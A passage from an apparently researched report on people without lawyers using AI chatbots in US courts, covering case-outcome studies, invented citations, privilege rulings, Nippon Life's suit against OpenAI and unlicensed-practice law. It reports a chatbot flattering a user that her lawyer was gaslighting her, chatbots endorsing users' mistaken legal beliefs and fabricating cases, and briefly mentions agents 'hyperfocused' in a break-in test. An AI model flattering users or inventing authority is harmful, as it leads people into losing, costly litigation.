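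The 18% comes from a sample of 1,600 complaints that includes complaints by lawyers. Lawyers probably filed most of them, because the sample comes from a public archive that depends on uploads by attorneys, journalists and researchers. The 18% is therefore not the share of self-represented people who use AI. If people without lawyers use AI more than lawyers do, their share is higher. Georgetown Law's response wrongly describes all 1,600 complaints as filings by people without lawyers.

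Georgetown Law also doubts the detector, citing research showing that such programs wrongly flag non-native English speakers and can miss AI text that has been paraphrased. The single false alarm in 800 complaints is a good answer to the general worry about legal writing, but a weaker one for lay writers, who wrote few of those complaints.

Cohen-Sasson studied only self-represented people, using 12,842 of their complaints in civil rights cases and in a mixed group of cases under other federal statutes. The study scored each complaint on three features of AI prose: sentences of even length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints written before ChatGPT also scored above the cut-off, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted that earlier rate. This left an increase of 13.9 percentage points among free-form complaints and 4.3 points among those on standard court forms. The free-form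 increase was 10.3 points with a stricter cut-off and 15.4 with a looser one.

This measure cannot show whether a particular person used AI. Some of the complaints it flags must have been written without AI, and it misses people who used a chatbot only for research or translation. But the share of complaints it flagged rose almost in step with the number of ChatGPT users from quarter to quarter, which would be unlikely if the measure were picking up something else.

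### How their cases ended

Cohen-Sasson compared flagged complaints with the rest of the free-form complaints that self-represented people filed after ChatGPT's release.

| | Flagged as AI-like | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiff not seen earlier in the data | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Court dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
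| Plaintiff won, where a judgment named a winner | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The last row means little, because only 47 flagged cases had a clear winner and the plaintiff won about three of them. Self-represented plaintiffs in federal court also lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, before chatbots were widely used, according to a study cited in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*.

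Cohen-Sasson offers three possible reasons for the gap in dismissals, though the study can't separate them. A federal complaint survives if its facts make a plausible claim, and AI is better at supplying citations than at drawing those facts out of the plaintiff. Easier drafting may also bring in weaker cases. Or the chatbot may have agreed with the user's view of the law and made a weak claim look strong. The third explanation would fit what surveys and tests have found about mistaken beliefs. An American worker who is wrongly sure that it is illegal to fire someone out of dislike could ask for a complaint and receive a polished one, full of citations, about a lawful firing.

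Timing may also explain part of the gap. Flagged complaints are newer on average, and the results include only cases that have ended. Cases that end quickly are often dismissals. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that pending cases could distort the results.

Shah and Levy dealt with this problem by comparing only outcomes within 180 days of filing, for cases that had all been open at least that long. They looked at every self-represented case, whether or not AI seemed to be involved. Of the cases that ended in that time, judges dismissed 60% before ChatGPT and 63% afterwards. Settlements rose from 20% to 23%, losses on the merits fell from 19% to 13%, and outright wins stayed under 1%.

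The two studies are more compatible than they seem. Flagged complaints were about 18% of the finished cases in Cohen-Sasson's comparison. If judges dismissed them 7.5 percentage points more often, the dismissal rate for the whole group would rise by only 1.3 points, which Shah and Levy could easily miss. So the surge hasn't visibly lowered the quality of self-represented cases as a whole, nor has AI visibly raised it.

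### Invented cases

Since 2023, Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, has kept a public list of court decisions about filings with AI hallucinations, most often citations of cases that don't exist. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported that the list held 1,600 cases in June 2026, with the most from the United States, followed by Canada, Australia and Britain. By October it held 2,184, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company blog.

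Self-represented litigants account for most of the American cases, according to an October 2025 analysis of the list by Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, quoted in Willison (2025). A later count supports this. In February 2026, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi cited the list as showing 239 American cases involving lawyers, and eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026) checked that figure and found it about right. The list had passed 700 cases worldwide by then. If two thirds of those were American, as now, lawyers were responsible for at most about half of the American cases.

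The list can't show how often people file invented citations. A case appears only if somebody noticed the error, a judge wrote about it and a reader or Charlotin found the decision. Judges in small claims courts often give no written reasons, so the list's coverage is probably worst in the courts that ordinary people use most. The count of 1,492 also can't be turned into a rate. Self-represented people took part in more than 41,000 federal cases in 2025 alone, and nobody has checked those cases for false citations.

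It also records only one kind of mistake. If a tenant loses after citing a real statute that doesn't help her, her case won't be on the list. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* points out that no database tracks how often people win with AI.

### What judges did with particular litigants

Sohyon Warner's case is one of the better documented examples of a person who used AI and came out ahead on at least one issue. Warner was suing the fuel-pump maker Gilbarco in Michigan over her treatment at work, and her lawyers had withdrawn. Gilbarco's lawyers questioned her at length about her use of ChatGPT, then asked the court to make her hand over everything about it. She argued in writing that they wanted her private thinking about the case and had found no decision that supported their request.

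The magistrate judge agreed. His order in *Warner v. Gilbarco* (Patti, 2026) quotes several passages of Warner's reply with approval, though it doesn't reveal whether ChatGPT wrote them. He also remarked that the company had relied on a news article "posing rhetorical questions". Warner lost almost everything else. The judge refused her requests for more documents and for penalties against Gilbarco, warned her about filing notices that the rules don't allow, and ordered her to sign releases for her medical records. He also noted that she had never questioned a single witness.

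MLex also reports "some early success", but not a final win, for a man named Zhong and his son, who drafted their own lawsuits with AI.

Other people made things worse for themselves. The Decoder reports in *The AI justice gap solution* that a litigant named Sauve filed a complaint drafted with AI, then made 50 more filings. The court dismissed the case for a second time and said it would shred anything further. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* reports that a plaintiff named Brownfield was fined for citations that AI had invented. He asked a more senior judge to cancel the fine, arguing that earlier decisions entitle people without lawyers to more leniency. His was one of more than a dozen recent suits by workers against employers, including Dell and Fox News, in which judges warned or punished plaintiffs over false citations.

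Brownfield is partly right about leniency. American federal judges must read a lay person's filing generously and often overlook technical defects. But the federal rule against baseless filings covers anyone who signs a court document, and it requires them to make a reasonable check of the law first. A Brooklyn court, quoted in NYSBA's *Pro Se Advocacy in the AI Era*, held that a self-represented litigant "acquires no greater rights than any other litigant". Some judges require both lawyers and lay people to disclose their use of AI or certify that they have checked its output, and a few forbid its use.

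In practice, lay people often get off more lightly than lawyers. Charlotin lists an Alberta case from July 2025 in which the court disregarded a lay litigant's false citations, while an Israeli court the same year denied a lay litigant's motion that contained false citations. A judge can also report a lawyer to her licensing body, but a lay person has no licence to lose. However, a lay person who cites invented cases puts their own claim at risk, whereas a lawyer mostly damages a client's case and her own reputation. If a judge dismisses the lay person's claim for good, a better complaint later won't revive it.

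### Who pays, and who gains

Filing a federal lawsuit costs $405 unless the court waives the fee, and a person who loses may have spent months on a claim that an adviser would have discouraged in a short conversation.

The opponent has to answer whatever the litigant files, and usually has to pay its own lawyer even if it wins. One opponent, the insurer Nippon Life, has sued OpenAI over such costs. The burden isn't always on a big company. In another Brooklyn case that NYSBA describes, a defendant without a lawyer filed motions written by AI, and the plaintiff's lawyer and the court had to check the citations.

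Courts have to read all of these filings. Shah and Levy counted the entries on court dockets, which record every motion, response and order, for the first 180 days of each self-represented case. By spring 2025, the total per court was 158% above its level before AI. There were nearly twice as many cases, and each produced an average of 38% more entries (23.3, up from 16.9). The extra cases by themselves would account for slightly more than half of the increase. Cases with lawyers also produced 23% more entries.

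Self-represented cases are not taking longer to finish, which suggests that judges and their staff have kept up with the work so far. Shah and Levy doubt this can last, since only Congress can add judges. Docket entries are a crude measure of that work, though, because a two-line scheduling order counts the same as a fifty-page motion.

These drawbacks have to be weighed against the claims that people would not otherwise have made. More than 900 self-represented cases a quarter now settle within six months of filing, up from about 390. Dismissals rose from about 1,200 a quarter to more than 2,500, so there were two or three additional dismissals for each additional settlement. That isn't clearly a bad result if the settlements were fair, but the records don't show what the parties agreed, and some defendants may have paid a small sum to end a weak case. Some of these plaintiffs would also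 have sued without AI.

Cohen-Sasson argues that being heard is valuable in itself, even for people who lose. This is true for some people, but less so for a plaintiff whose chatbot told him he would win.

The gains may not go mainly to the poorest people. The share of self-represented litigants who had the filing fee waived fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Total filings rose by more than half, so the number of poor litigants probably rose too, but more slowly than the number who could pay.

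These figures all come from federal courts, but state and local courts handle more than 90% of American civil cases, including most disputes over rent, debt and divorce. AI might help people more in those courts, though nobody has measured this yet. The rules there are simpler, and a larger share of the people without lawyers are defendants, who can avoid an automatic loss by filing a decent reply on time.

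### Can the other side read the conversation?

People tell chatbots things they would not tell an opponent. A tenant might type, "I did spill wine on the carpet, but can he prove it?" If the dispute reaches court, her landlord may ask for that message, and American judges disagree about when he is entitled to see it.

Two rules might protect her. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential conversations between a client and a lawyer when their purpose is legal advice. The work-product rule protects material that someone prepared because of a current or expected lawsuit from the opponent's requests for documents. This second protection is weaker, since a court can override it if the opponent badly needs the material.

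The government won the first ruling. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to work out his defence after learning that he was under investigation. His lawyers had not told him to do this. When FBI agents searched his home, they seized about 31 documents recording the conversations, and his lawyers claimed that attorney-client privilege and the work product doctrine protected the documents. Judge Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan disagreed and gave his reasons on 17 February 2026.

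In *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), attorney-client privilege did not cover Heppner's conversations with Claude because Claude is not a lawyer and the conversations were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on what users typed and to disclose it to others, including government authorities. The judge found it a closer call whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice, but held that he had to be seeking it from Claude, and Claude's responses state that it can't give any. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. Heppner also gave up privilege over what his lawyers had told him when he typed it into Claude. The work-product claim failed because no lawyer had asked for the documents and, in Rakoff's view, the rule exists to protect lawyers' thinking.

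Warner won her ruling on 10 February, the same day that Rakoff announced his decision from the bench. Patti held that her ChatGPT material was work product, because the federal rule for civil cases covers documents prepared by a "party" and Warner was acting as her own lawyer. A person forfeits this protection by disclosing the material to an opponent, or in a way that makes it likely to reach one. Patti held that using ChatGPT did not forfeit it, since he regarded AI programs as "tools, not persons". These reasons were a second ground for the decision, because he had also rejected most of Gilbarco's motion as too late.

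The law firm Perkins Coie argues in *Heppner and Gilbarco* that the judges applied the same principles to different facts. The facts do explain much of the difference between the rulings. Heppner's was a criminal case, he had lawyers but did not consult them, and agents found the documents in a search, so the civil rule that helped Warner did not apply. But the judges also disagreed on the law. Rakoff expressly rejected an earlier decision that had protected material a party prepared without a lawyer's direction. He also treated Claude as an outsider Heppner had shared his notes with, while Patti saw ChatGPT as closer to a word processor.

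Later civil rulings have mostly followed Patti. On 30 March 2026, in *Morgan v. V2X*, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado protected the work a self-represented plaintiff had done with AI to prepare his case. The plaintiff still had to disclose which tool he used, as Kirkland & Ellis' *A Federal Court Charts a Path on AI* (2026) explains. The court also limited the use of AI on the other side's confidential documents, so a litigant who pastes such documents into an ordinary chatbot to have them explained may break a court order.

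In June, a Texas business court privately reviewed ChatGPT conversations that a plaintiff had withheld, and rejected the argument that a non-lawyer gives up protection by using ChatGPT. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) notes that the judge openly declined to follow the contrary federal ruling. The next day, according to the law firm Jones Walker, a New York state judge blocked a demand for a litigant's entire ChatGPT account.

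TechSpot's August headline, *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026), is therefore too sweeping for people already in a civil lawsuit but closer to the truth for everyone else, because work-product protection begins only when a person is preparing for a lawsuit. Most people ask a chatbot long before that, when they are trying to find out whether they have a problem. The tenant's question about the wine, typed on the day she moved out, might have no protection. She can get the same legal information by asking, "Who pays if a tenant stains a carpet?" and leaving out what she did.

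## Does an AI assistant practise law without a licence?

By October 2026 no American court had decided whether a company breaks the law when its chatbot gives someone legal advice. Every state forbids the unauthorized practice of law, which means doing work reserved for lawyers without a licence. Much of what people ask assistants for fits that description. If an assistant tells a Boston tenant that her landlord owes her for the television and drafts a letter demanding the money, it has done what she might have hired a lawyer to do. But the rules developed to govern people and the firms that employ them. An insurer's lawsuit against OpenAI is one of the first tests of whether they apply to chatbots.

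### Where the rules came from

Many American states once let almost anyone practise law. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites New Hampshire, where an 1842 law extended the right to every citizen over 21, and Indiana, whose 1851 constitution extended it to every voter. Illinois was stricter, and in *Robb v. Smith* (1841) its Supreme Court rejected a court paper that an unlicensed agent had signed for the plaintiff. The judges said the licensing rule protected litigants from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders".

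Those early rules mostly concerned who could act for someone else in court. In the late 1800s lawyers began to lose other work to banks, title companies and collection agencies, which drew up documents and advised customers as part of their business. Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services in 1917. The American Bar Association set up a committee on unauthorized practice in 1930, and state bar associations took many of these businesses to court. Judges came to treat advising people and preparing documents outside court as legal practice too.

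Bar leaders said they were protecting the public, but they were also protecting their members' income. For a 1981 article, *Policing the Professional Monopoly*, the law professor Deborah Rhode surveyed the bodies that enforced the rules against unlicensed practice. She found that only about 2% of the matters they handled came from customers who alleged a specific injury.

Both purposes still matter for chatbots. A judge who sees the rules as protection for clients will want to know whether ChatGPT's advice hurts the people who take it, but one who simply applies the ban on corporate practice does not need to know.

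### Books, forms and typists

Definitions of legal practice differ between states, but most depend on whether someone applies the law to a particular person's situation. According to Kaplan's (2026) *Memorandum Opinion Granting Motion to Dismiss and Order*, legal practice in New York includes legal advice "directed to particular clients", but not publications that state the law for any interested reader. The Illinois definition is broader. Under a 1933 decision, which Nippon Life (2026) quotes in its complaint against OpenAI, it covers preparing court papers and legal documents of all kinds, and all advice to clients on legal matters.

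People may always do their own legal work. A tenant who asks ChatGPT about her lease breaks no licensing rule, and neither does a plaintiff who files a complaint that ChatGPT wrote. A neighbour who asks ChatGPT about the tenant's problem and passes on the advice is less clearly within the rules, because that means advising someone else.

Books are the clearest exception. In 1967, New York's highest court cleared Norman Dacey's *How to Avoid Probate!*, even though it contained sample forms and advice on filling them in, because Dacey was addressing the public at large. In 1978, Florida's Supreme Court was stricter with Marilyn Brumbaugh, who ran a typing service for people getting divorced. She could sell blank forms and type in whatever her customers wrote down for her, but she could not tell them which forms they needed or how to answer the questions.

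The Second Circuit's *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025) cites a New York case from 2002 that applied the same idea. A paralegal had used "independent judgment" to help a client fill in a form without a lawyer's supervision, and the court held that this was practising law. Selling a form or copying text into one is therefore lawful, but deciding for someone else what belongs in each box requires a licence.

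### When software chooses the clause

Quicken Family Lawyer, a program from the 1990s, contained more than 100 legal forms. It asked users about themselves, suggested which documents they needed, and added or removed clauses depending on their answers. A Texas committee that enforces the licensing rules sued the publisher, Parsons Technology. In January 1999 a federal judge in Dallas held that Parsons was doing more than publishing a book of forms and was practising law, and banned sales of the program in Texas.

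Within months, the Texas legislature amended the definition of legal practice to exclude books, forms, software and websites that carry a clear and conspicuous statement that they are no substitute for a lawyer's advice. The appeals court then cancelled the ban. The original decision now serves mainly as an example of how a judge may reason where no such exemption exists.

The federal appeals court for California and other western states used similar reasoning in *In re Reynoso* (2007), about a website that prepared bankruptcy papers. The software determined where to put the customer's information and which property she could claim to protect from creditors, and it supplied the legal citations. The court held that the site's owner had engaged in unauthorized practice, even though a program did this work.

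In *Janson v. LegalZoom* (2011), the judge focused more on the people behind the software. Customers in Missouri answered LegalZoom's online questions, and its program turned the answers into a will or the papers for setting up a business. Employees then checked these documents for completeness, spelling and consistency. Some customers sued to recover what they had paid.

Missouri had allowed the sale of do-it-yourself divorce kits since 1978, but the judge held that LegalZoom provided more than a kit because of what its employees did. She also reasoned that the program could choose clauses under Missouri law only because a person had written it to do so. LegalZoom settled just before trial, so no jury heard the case and no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

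*Janson* would help OpenAI in one respect, because nobody at OpenAI reads a will that ChatGPT drafts before the user sees it, and nobody wrote rules for choosing its clauses. The Texas and bankruptcy cases are less helpful, since those judges looked at what the software did for the customer. ChatGPT does much more than Quicken Family Lawyer did, since it can take a story in the user's own words and decide which facts matter.

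An assistant gives more reliable answers when it asks for the missing facts and applies the law to them, but this also makes its answers look more like legal practice. An assistant that only stated the general law would be easier to defend in court, but the tenant with the leaking roof would have to work out for herself that the clause in her lease has no effect.

### A settled claim, reopened with ChatGPT

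Graciela Dela Torre had long-term disability cover from Nippon Life Insurance Company of America through her employer, Nippon Express USA. According to the insurer's complaint, she claimed in 2019 for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. The insurer paid until November 2021, then decided that she no longer met the policy's definition of disability. She sued, and the two sides settled on 2 January 2024. She received a payment, gave up all claims connected with the policy, and agreed to a dismissal "with prejudice", meaning she could not bring the claim again.

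A year later she wrote to her lawyer that the settlement rested on errors and missing documents. He replied on 7 January 2025 that nothing important had been left out, that she had signed a release, and that the case could no longer be reopened. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. According to the complaint's paraphrase, ChatGPT answered that he was, because he had invalidated her feelings and deflected responsibility. She dismissed her lawyers and carried on with ChatGPT.

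If this account is accurate, it is a clear example of sycophancy. Her question invited agreement, and the answer dealt with the tone of the lawyer's letter when she needed to know whether he was right about the law.

He was nearly right. Federal Rule 60(b) lets a judge reopen a finished case on a few grounds, including fraud and newly discovered evidence, but anyone relying on either of those must apply within a year. ChatGPT drafted a motion for Dela Torre on both grounds, arguing that her lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page and that she had not seen some of the terms. She filed it on 22 January 2025, two days before the year ran out. ChatGPT had found a rule that applied to finished cases, and the motion met a deadline that many people without a lawyer would have missed. The judge still refused on 13 February, writing that her "second thoughts are not a valid reason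 to reopen this lawsuit".

According to the complaint, Dela Torre followed that motion with 21 more motions, a subpoena, and eight notices and statements in the closed case. She also started a new lawsuit against two other companies and added Nippon Life to it in March 2025. For that suit, the insurer lists 44 motions, demands and similar papers, and 14 requests for judicial notice, which ask a judge to accept a fact without proof. One document is in both lists, so the total after the first motion is 87 documents. News reports give smaller numbers, apparently because they count only some kinds of document.

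The insurer says that ChatGPT wrote all the filings. Its evidence includes their style and the small icons in their headings, such as scales of justice, which ChatGPT also uses in its replies. One filing cites *Carr v. Gateway* as a 2013 decision of a federal court in South Carolina, but no such decision exists. When someone asked ChatGPT whether it knew the case, it gave the same false citation and year. This match is good evidence that the citation came from ChatGPT if the question didn't contain it, although models often accept a false premise about a case. The Illinois Supreme Court did decide a *Carr v. Gateway* about an arbitration clause in 2011, so ChatGPT may have garbled a real case.

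### What the insurer has to prove

Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago on 4 March 2026. It is seeking $300,000 for its legal costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order barring OpenAI from helping Dela Torre or from practising law in Illinois.

The insurer's first claim is tortious interference with a contract, which means wrongly getting someone to break an agreement. It must show that there was a valid contract, that OpenAI knew of it, that OpenAI intentionally and unjustifiably induced Dela Torre to break it, that she did so as a result, and that the breach caused a loss. In its complaint, the insurer argues that OpenAI knew of the settlement because Dela Torre described it to ChatGPT, and that OpenAI acted intentionally because, it alleges, OpenAI designs ChatGPT to keep people talking.

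This is probably the weakest claim. Designing a product to hold people's attention does not mean a company wants a user to break a particular settlement, and there is no sign that any employee knew this settlement existed. Asking a judge to set aside a settlement also arguably does not break it.

The second claim is abuse of process, the use of court procedures for an improper purpose. The insurer argues that Dela Torre filed papers out of anger, to harass the company and its lawyer, and that OpenAI aided her. This claim does not depend on whether ChatGPT can practise law. But the insurer has to prove Dela Torre's motive first, and a person who wrongly believes that she has a good case isn't necessarily harassing anyone. If ChatGPT kept telling her that her arguments were sound, it is more likely that she sincerely believed them.

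The third claim, unlicensed practice, is the one that could affect every other assistant. Its difficulty is that licensing rules chiefly protect the person who receives bad advice, and Nippon Life is that person's opponent. In 2023 a federal judge in another Illinois court dismissed a small law firm's suit against DoNotPay, a company that advertised a "robot lawyer", because the firm could not show that DoNotPay had harmed it. Nippon Life can at least point to its legal bills as evidence of harm.

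### The Illinois statute that the insurer left out

Illinois has two statutes on unauthorized practice. The insurer relies on the Attorney Act, which dates from the 1800s and bars any "person" from practising as a lawyer without a licence. The other is the Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act of 1917, which bars corporations from providing legal services to customers. Kalish calls the 1917 Act the obvious fit for a company that allegedly gives legal advice through a chatbot, but the complaint does not use it.

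The omission lets OpenAI dispute whether a chatbot is a "person" who practises law under the Attorney Act. OpenAI would not have that argument under the 1917 Act, because the defendant would be the corporation itself. The judge would only have to decide whether it had provided legal services.

The difference may be smaller than it looks. In Illinois statutes "person" can include a company, and the 1933 decision cited in the complaint was against an association, not an individual. A judge could treat OpenAI as the person practising law and ChatGPT as the means. The insurer could also try to add the 1917 Act to the complaint, though it might need the judge's permission.

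### Is ChatGPT only a tool?

OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case in May 2026. According to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026), the company argued that ChatGPT is not a person and does not have "any degree of legal knowledge or skill". It said Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use a tool to do so, and that the judges in her cases were responsible for deciding whether her arguments were any good. OpenAI also pointed out that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's answers as a substitute for professional advice.

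On the other two claims, the company argued that software that predicts the next words cannot have the knowledge or intent that the law requires. Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency, since it also praises ChatGPT as a helpful tool that widens access to justice. But the two positions are compatible, because a tool can be useful without understanding what it does, as a pocket calculator is. A more serious weakness in OpenAI's argument is that the unlicensed-practice claim may not depend on what ChatGPT knows. The publisher of Quicken Family Lawyer lost such a case in Texas, even though nobody thought its program understood the law.

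The insurer replied that OpenAI, not ChatGPT, is the defendant, and that a manufacturer is responsible for its tool. It argued that OpenAI showed its intent in how it trained the model, and knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors conversations. Automated monitoring for abuse is poor evidence of that knowledge, because scanning millions of chats for signs of danger does not alert anyone that a user in Illinois wants to reopen a settlement.

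Nippon Life also cited an academic paper arguing that AI agents show behaviour the law usually associates with intent, such as persisting and adapting without correction. It then filed OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which described the company's agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal. This evidence undercuts the description of an AI model as a mere word predictor. But agents pursuing a goal for hours in a security test are very different from a chatbot answering one user's requests, and a model's goals are not necessarily those of the company that made it.

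The timing of a change to OpenAI's terms may matter more. On 29 October 2025, after most of the events, the company barred the use of its services for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal advice, without a licensed professional's involvement. In The Indiana Lawyer's *Can ChatGPT practice law?*, a lawyer said this could help the insurer show that OpenAI knew of a problem and should have acted sooner. But the complaint describes the rule as a restriction on what users do with ChatGPT, and such a rule does little to help a tenant if ChatGPT still gives tailored advice.

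The same lawyer compared the case with Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The comparison is strained because Dela Torre did not write ChatGPT's replies.

Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the case is about product design, because whether a system provides only legal information depends on what its makers built it to do, regardless of its accuracy or disclaimers. The invented citation seems a minor part of the case, since Dela Torre would have lost even with perfect citations and the most damaging reply was about her feelings.

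Kalish writes that if an unlicensed friend had done what ChatGPT did, the case would be "open-and-shut". That may be true of the licensing claim, but the insurer would still have to prove the friend's intent for the other two claims. The insurer's lawsuit was still pending on 9 October 2026.

### Can a state forbid legal advice at all?

Advice is speech, and the First Amendment limits how far American governments can restrict speech. The most important case on legal advice concerns debt lawsuits in New York, not AI. These make up about a quarter of all lawsuits in the state's courts, and 70% to 90% of the people sued never respond, so they lose automatically. Many do not owe the money. The state offers a one-page tick-box form for responding, but some of the boxes baffle lay people, such as the one for a creditor who failed to "mitigate damages".

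The charity Upsolve wanted to train volunteers, including John Udo-Okon, a pastor in the South Bronx, to help people with this form. A volunteer would ask questions from a 12-page guide that outside experts had reviewed, then tell the person which boxes to tick. The help would be free, and anyone with a more complicated case would get a list of law firms that work without charge. Both sides agreed that this would be unauthorized practice of law in New York, so Upsolve argued that the ban violated its freedom of speech.

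The result depended on which test the court used. Strict scrutiny generally applies to laws that restrict speech because of its content, and few laws survive it. Intermediate scrutiny is much easier to satisfy, and requires that a law serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. In 2022 a trial judge applied strict scrutiny and let the programme go ahead.

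The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, overturned that decision in September 2025. The court agreed that the ban restricts speech, but held that the restriction applies without regard to content. According to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit* (2026), the court reasoned that whether the rules apply depends on the "purpose, focus, and circumstance" of the advice, not on its viewpoint.

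The case went back to the trial court, where Kaplan had taken over. On 6 March 2026 he dismissed it without hearing evidence. He stressed that a state doesn't have to choose the least restrictive rule, and that a rule is judged by how it serves the overall problem, not by whether it helps in a single case. Upsolve's lawyers at the Institute for Justice (2026) object that under this ruling no evidence could ever show that such a law restricts too much speech. They have a point, since a trial could have examined the guide's quality and the volunteers' results.

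The US Supreme Court refused to review the Second Circuit's decision on 30 March 2026. The next day, in *Chiles v. Salazar*, it ruled eight to one for a counsellor challenging Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors. A lawyer with a similar case about professional speech argues in *The Supreme Court Denied Cert in Kory v. Bonta* (2026) that speech that is itself a treatment now gets full protection and strict scrutiny. If that extends to legal advice, the Second Circuit applied the wrong test.

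The Colorado ruling may not extend to New York's rules, because Colorado restricted what licensed counsellors could say to their clients on one subject, while New York restricts who can advise clients on any legal subject. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to give professionals' speech less protection as a general rule, but it left states free to regulate professional conduct that happens to involve speech. Courts still disagree about whether licensing rules regulate speech or conduct. In 2024 another federal appeals court held that Texas could not stop a retired vet from advising pet owners by email, even under intermediate scrutiny. Upsolve has appealed against the dismissal, and the Cato Institute's *Upsolve v. James* (2026) describes the think tank's brief supporting the appeal.

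Upsolve's defeat is bad news for AI companies in New York, because its programme was far more cautious than a general-purpose assistant. An AI company might do better by comparing itself to Dacey. Upsolve could probably print its guide and give a copy to every debtor in the Bronx without breaking the law, but its volunteers can't go through the questions with one debtor and say what to tick. A chatbot is available to everyone, like the printed guide, but it answers one person about one case, like the volunteer. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, in a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it did at that early stage.

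### England and Germany

In England and Wales anyone may give general legal advice and charge for it. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves only six activities to authorised people: appearing in court for someone else, conducting litigation, preparing certain documents (mainly for land transfers and court cases), applying for probate, notarial work and administering oaths. Citizens Advice can therefore rely on volunteers who are not lawyers, and an assistant that tells a tenant in Leeds how to recover her deposit breaks no licensing rule.

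English law has separate rules for some subjects, including immigration, which people often ask chatbots about. Anyone who gives immigration advice as a business or a charity must be registered or professionally qualified, and giving it without authority is a crime.

The reserved list could also cover an assistant that does more than advise. A paid service that drafts a court claim is preparing a document for a court case, and an agent that files the claim for the user looks much like someone conducting litigation. Neither question seems to have reached an English court.

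German law is closer to the American approach. The Legal Services Act of 2008 (the Rechtsdienstleistungsgesetz) defines a legal service as any work on another person's specific affairs that requires a legal examination of the individual case. Nobody may provide one without statutory permission. Even people who offer legal help for free need guidance from someone legally qualified if they help people outside their own circle.

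In September 2021, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for civil cases, allowed Smartlaw, an online service that asks a series of questions and assembles a contract from the answers. The Hamburg bar had sued the publisher, and a court in Cologne had banned the service before an appeals court allowed it. The Federal Court held that Smartlaw combined prewritten passages for typical situations, much like a detailed book of forms, and did not examine any user's individual case.

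On nearly the same facts, German judges reached the opposite result to the Texas judge of 1999. Their reasoning protects guided interviews well but general-purpose assistants less well, because ChatGPT writes new text in response to the user's story, and a user who describes her dismissal and asks whether she should sue expects an opinion on her case. A German court could still decide, in line with OpenAI's argument in Chicago, that software cannot carry out a legal examination.

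### What courts have left open

The judge in Chicago could dismiss the claim without deciding whether ChatGPT practises law, if the insurer is the wrong party to bring it or chose the wrong statute. Companies would then learn very little. Even a clear answer would have limited force, because a federal trial judge can only predict how the Illinois Supreme Court, which has the final say, would read the state's statute. Other states also define the practice of law differently.

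No court has decided whether the Texas exemption for software covers an assistant that writes its own answers. The wording seems broad enough if the warning is conspicuous, but the legislators who passed the exemption in 1999 were thinking of programs that filled in forms. Courts have also not settled whether the First Amendment protects a company whose assistant gives individual legal advice, or whether users have a right to receive that advice.

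It's also unclear what a company would have to do if it lost. An order not to practise law could require its assistant to refuse all legal questions, or could let it explain the law but not draft court papers. Refusing all legal questions would do the most harm to people with no other source of help.

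## How should the licensing rules change?

Proposals for changing the American licensing rules range from tighter limits on chatbots to an exemption for any software that carries a warning. Most specify who may give legal advice and how it must be labelled. Almost none would make an assistant more likely to notice that a tenant has misunderstood the law, which matters far more to her than whether the company has a licence.

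| Approach | Example | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter rules for chatbots | New York Senate Bill 7263-A | Not law; sent to the Senate Rules Committee in June |
| Exemption with a disclaimer | Texas Government Code, section 81.101(c) | In force since 1999 |
| Exemption with a disclaimer | Utah's draft change to its rule 4-802 | Proposed in August 2026 |
| Supervised trial | Utah's regulatory sandbox | Open since 2020, pilot due to end in 2027 |
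| Promise not to prosecute | Colorado's non-prosecution policy | Three-year pilot from September 2025 |
| Ordinary consumer protection | Federal order against DoNotPay | Approved in January 2025 |
| Limits set by the company | OpenAI's usage policy | Wording dates from October 2025 |

### Whom the ban restrains now

Regulators rarely prosecute the unauthorized practice of law, and ChatGPT has answered legal questions for four years without a licensing regulator stopping it. The Utah Supreme Court Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform's *Workgroup Meeting* (2026) includes a draft report by a group that advises the court on legal technology. The report notes that tax software applies the law to a customer's facts and produces a document, which would break the rules in some states, yet nobody proposes to shut it down. It also cites research showing that lawyers report unlicensed practice more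 often than customers do.

The group says that legal technology is thriving under the present rules, but also that fear of prosecution holds it back. Both can be true if the fear falls mainly on small organisations. A company with a large legal department can accept a slight risk of a lawsuit, but a legal aid office often can't. The charity Upsolve asked a court for permission to have volunteers help debtors with a one-page form, and it lost. By then, any debtor in the Bronx could ask ChatGPT the same questions.

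Sateesh Nori, who works in legal services in New York, gave the Utah group another example in May 2026. His organisation has built Roxanne, which deals with poor housing conditions, and Depositron, which helps tenants recover their deposits. Both might have to close if New York restricted legal advice from chatbots.

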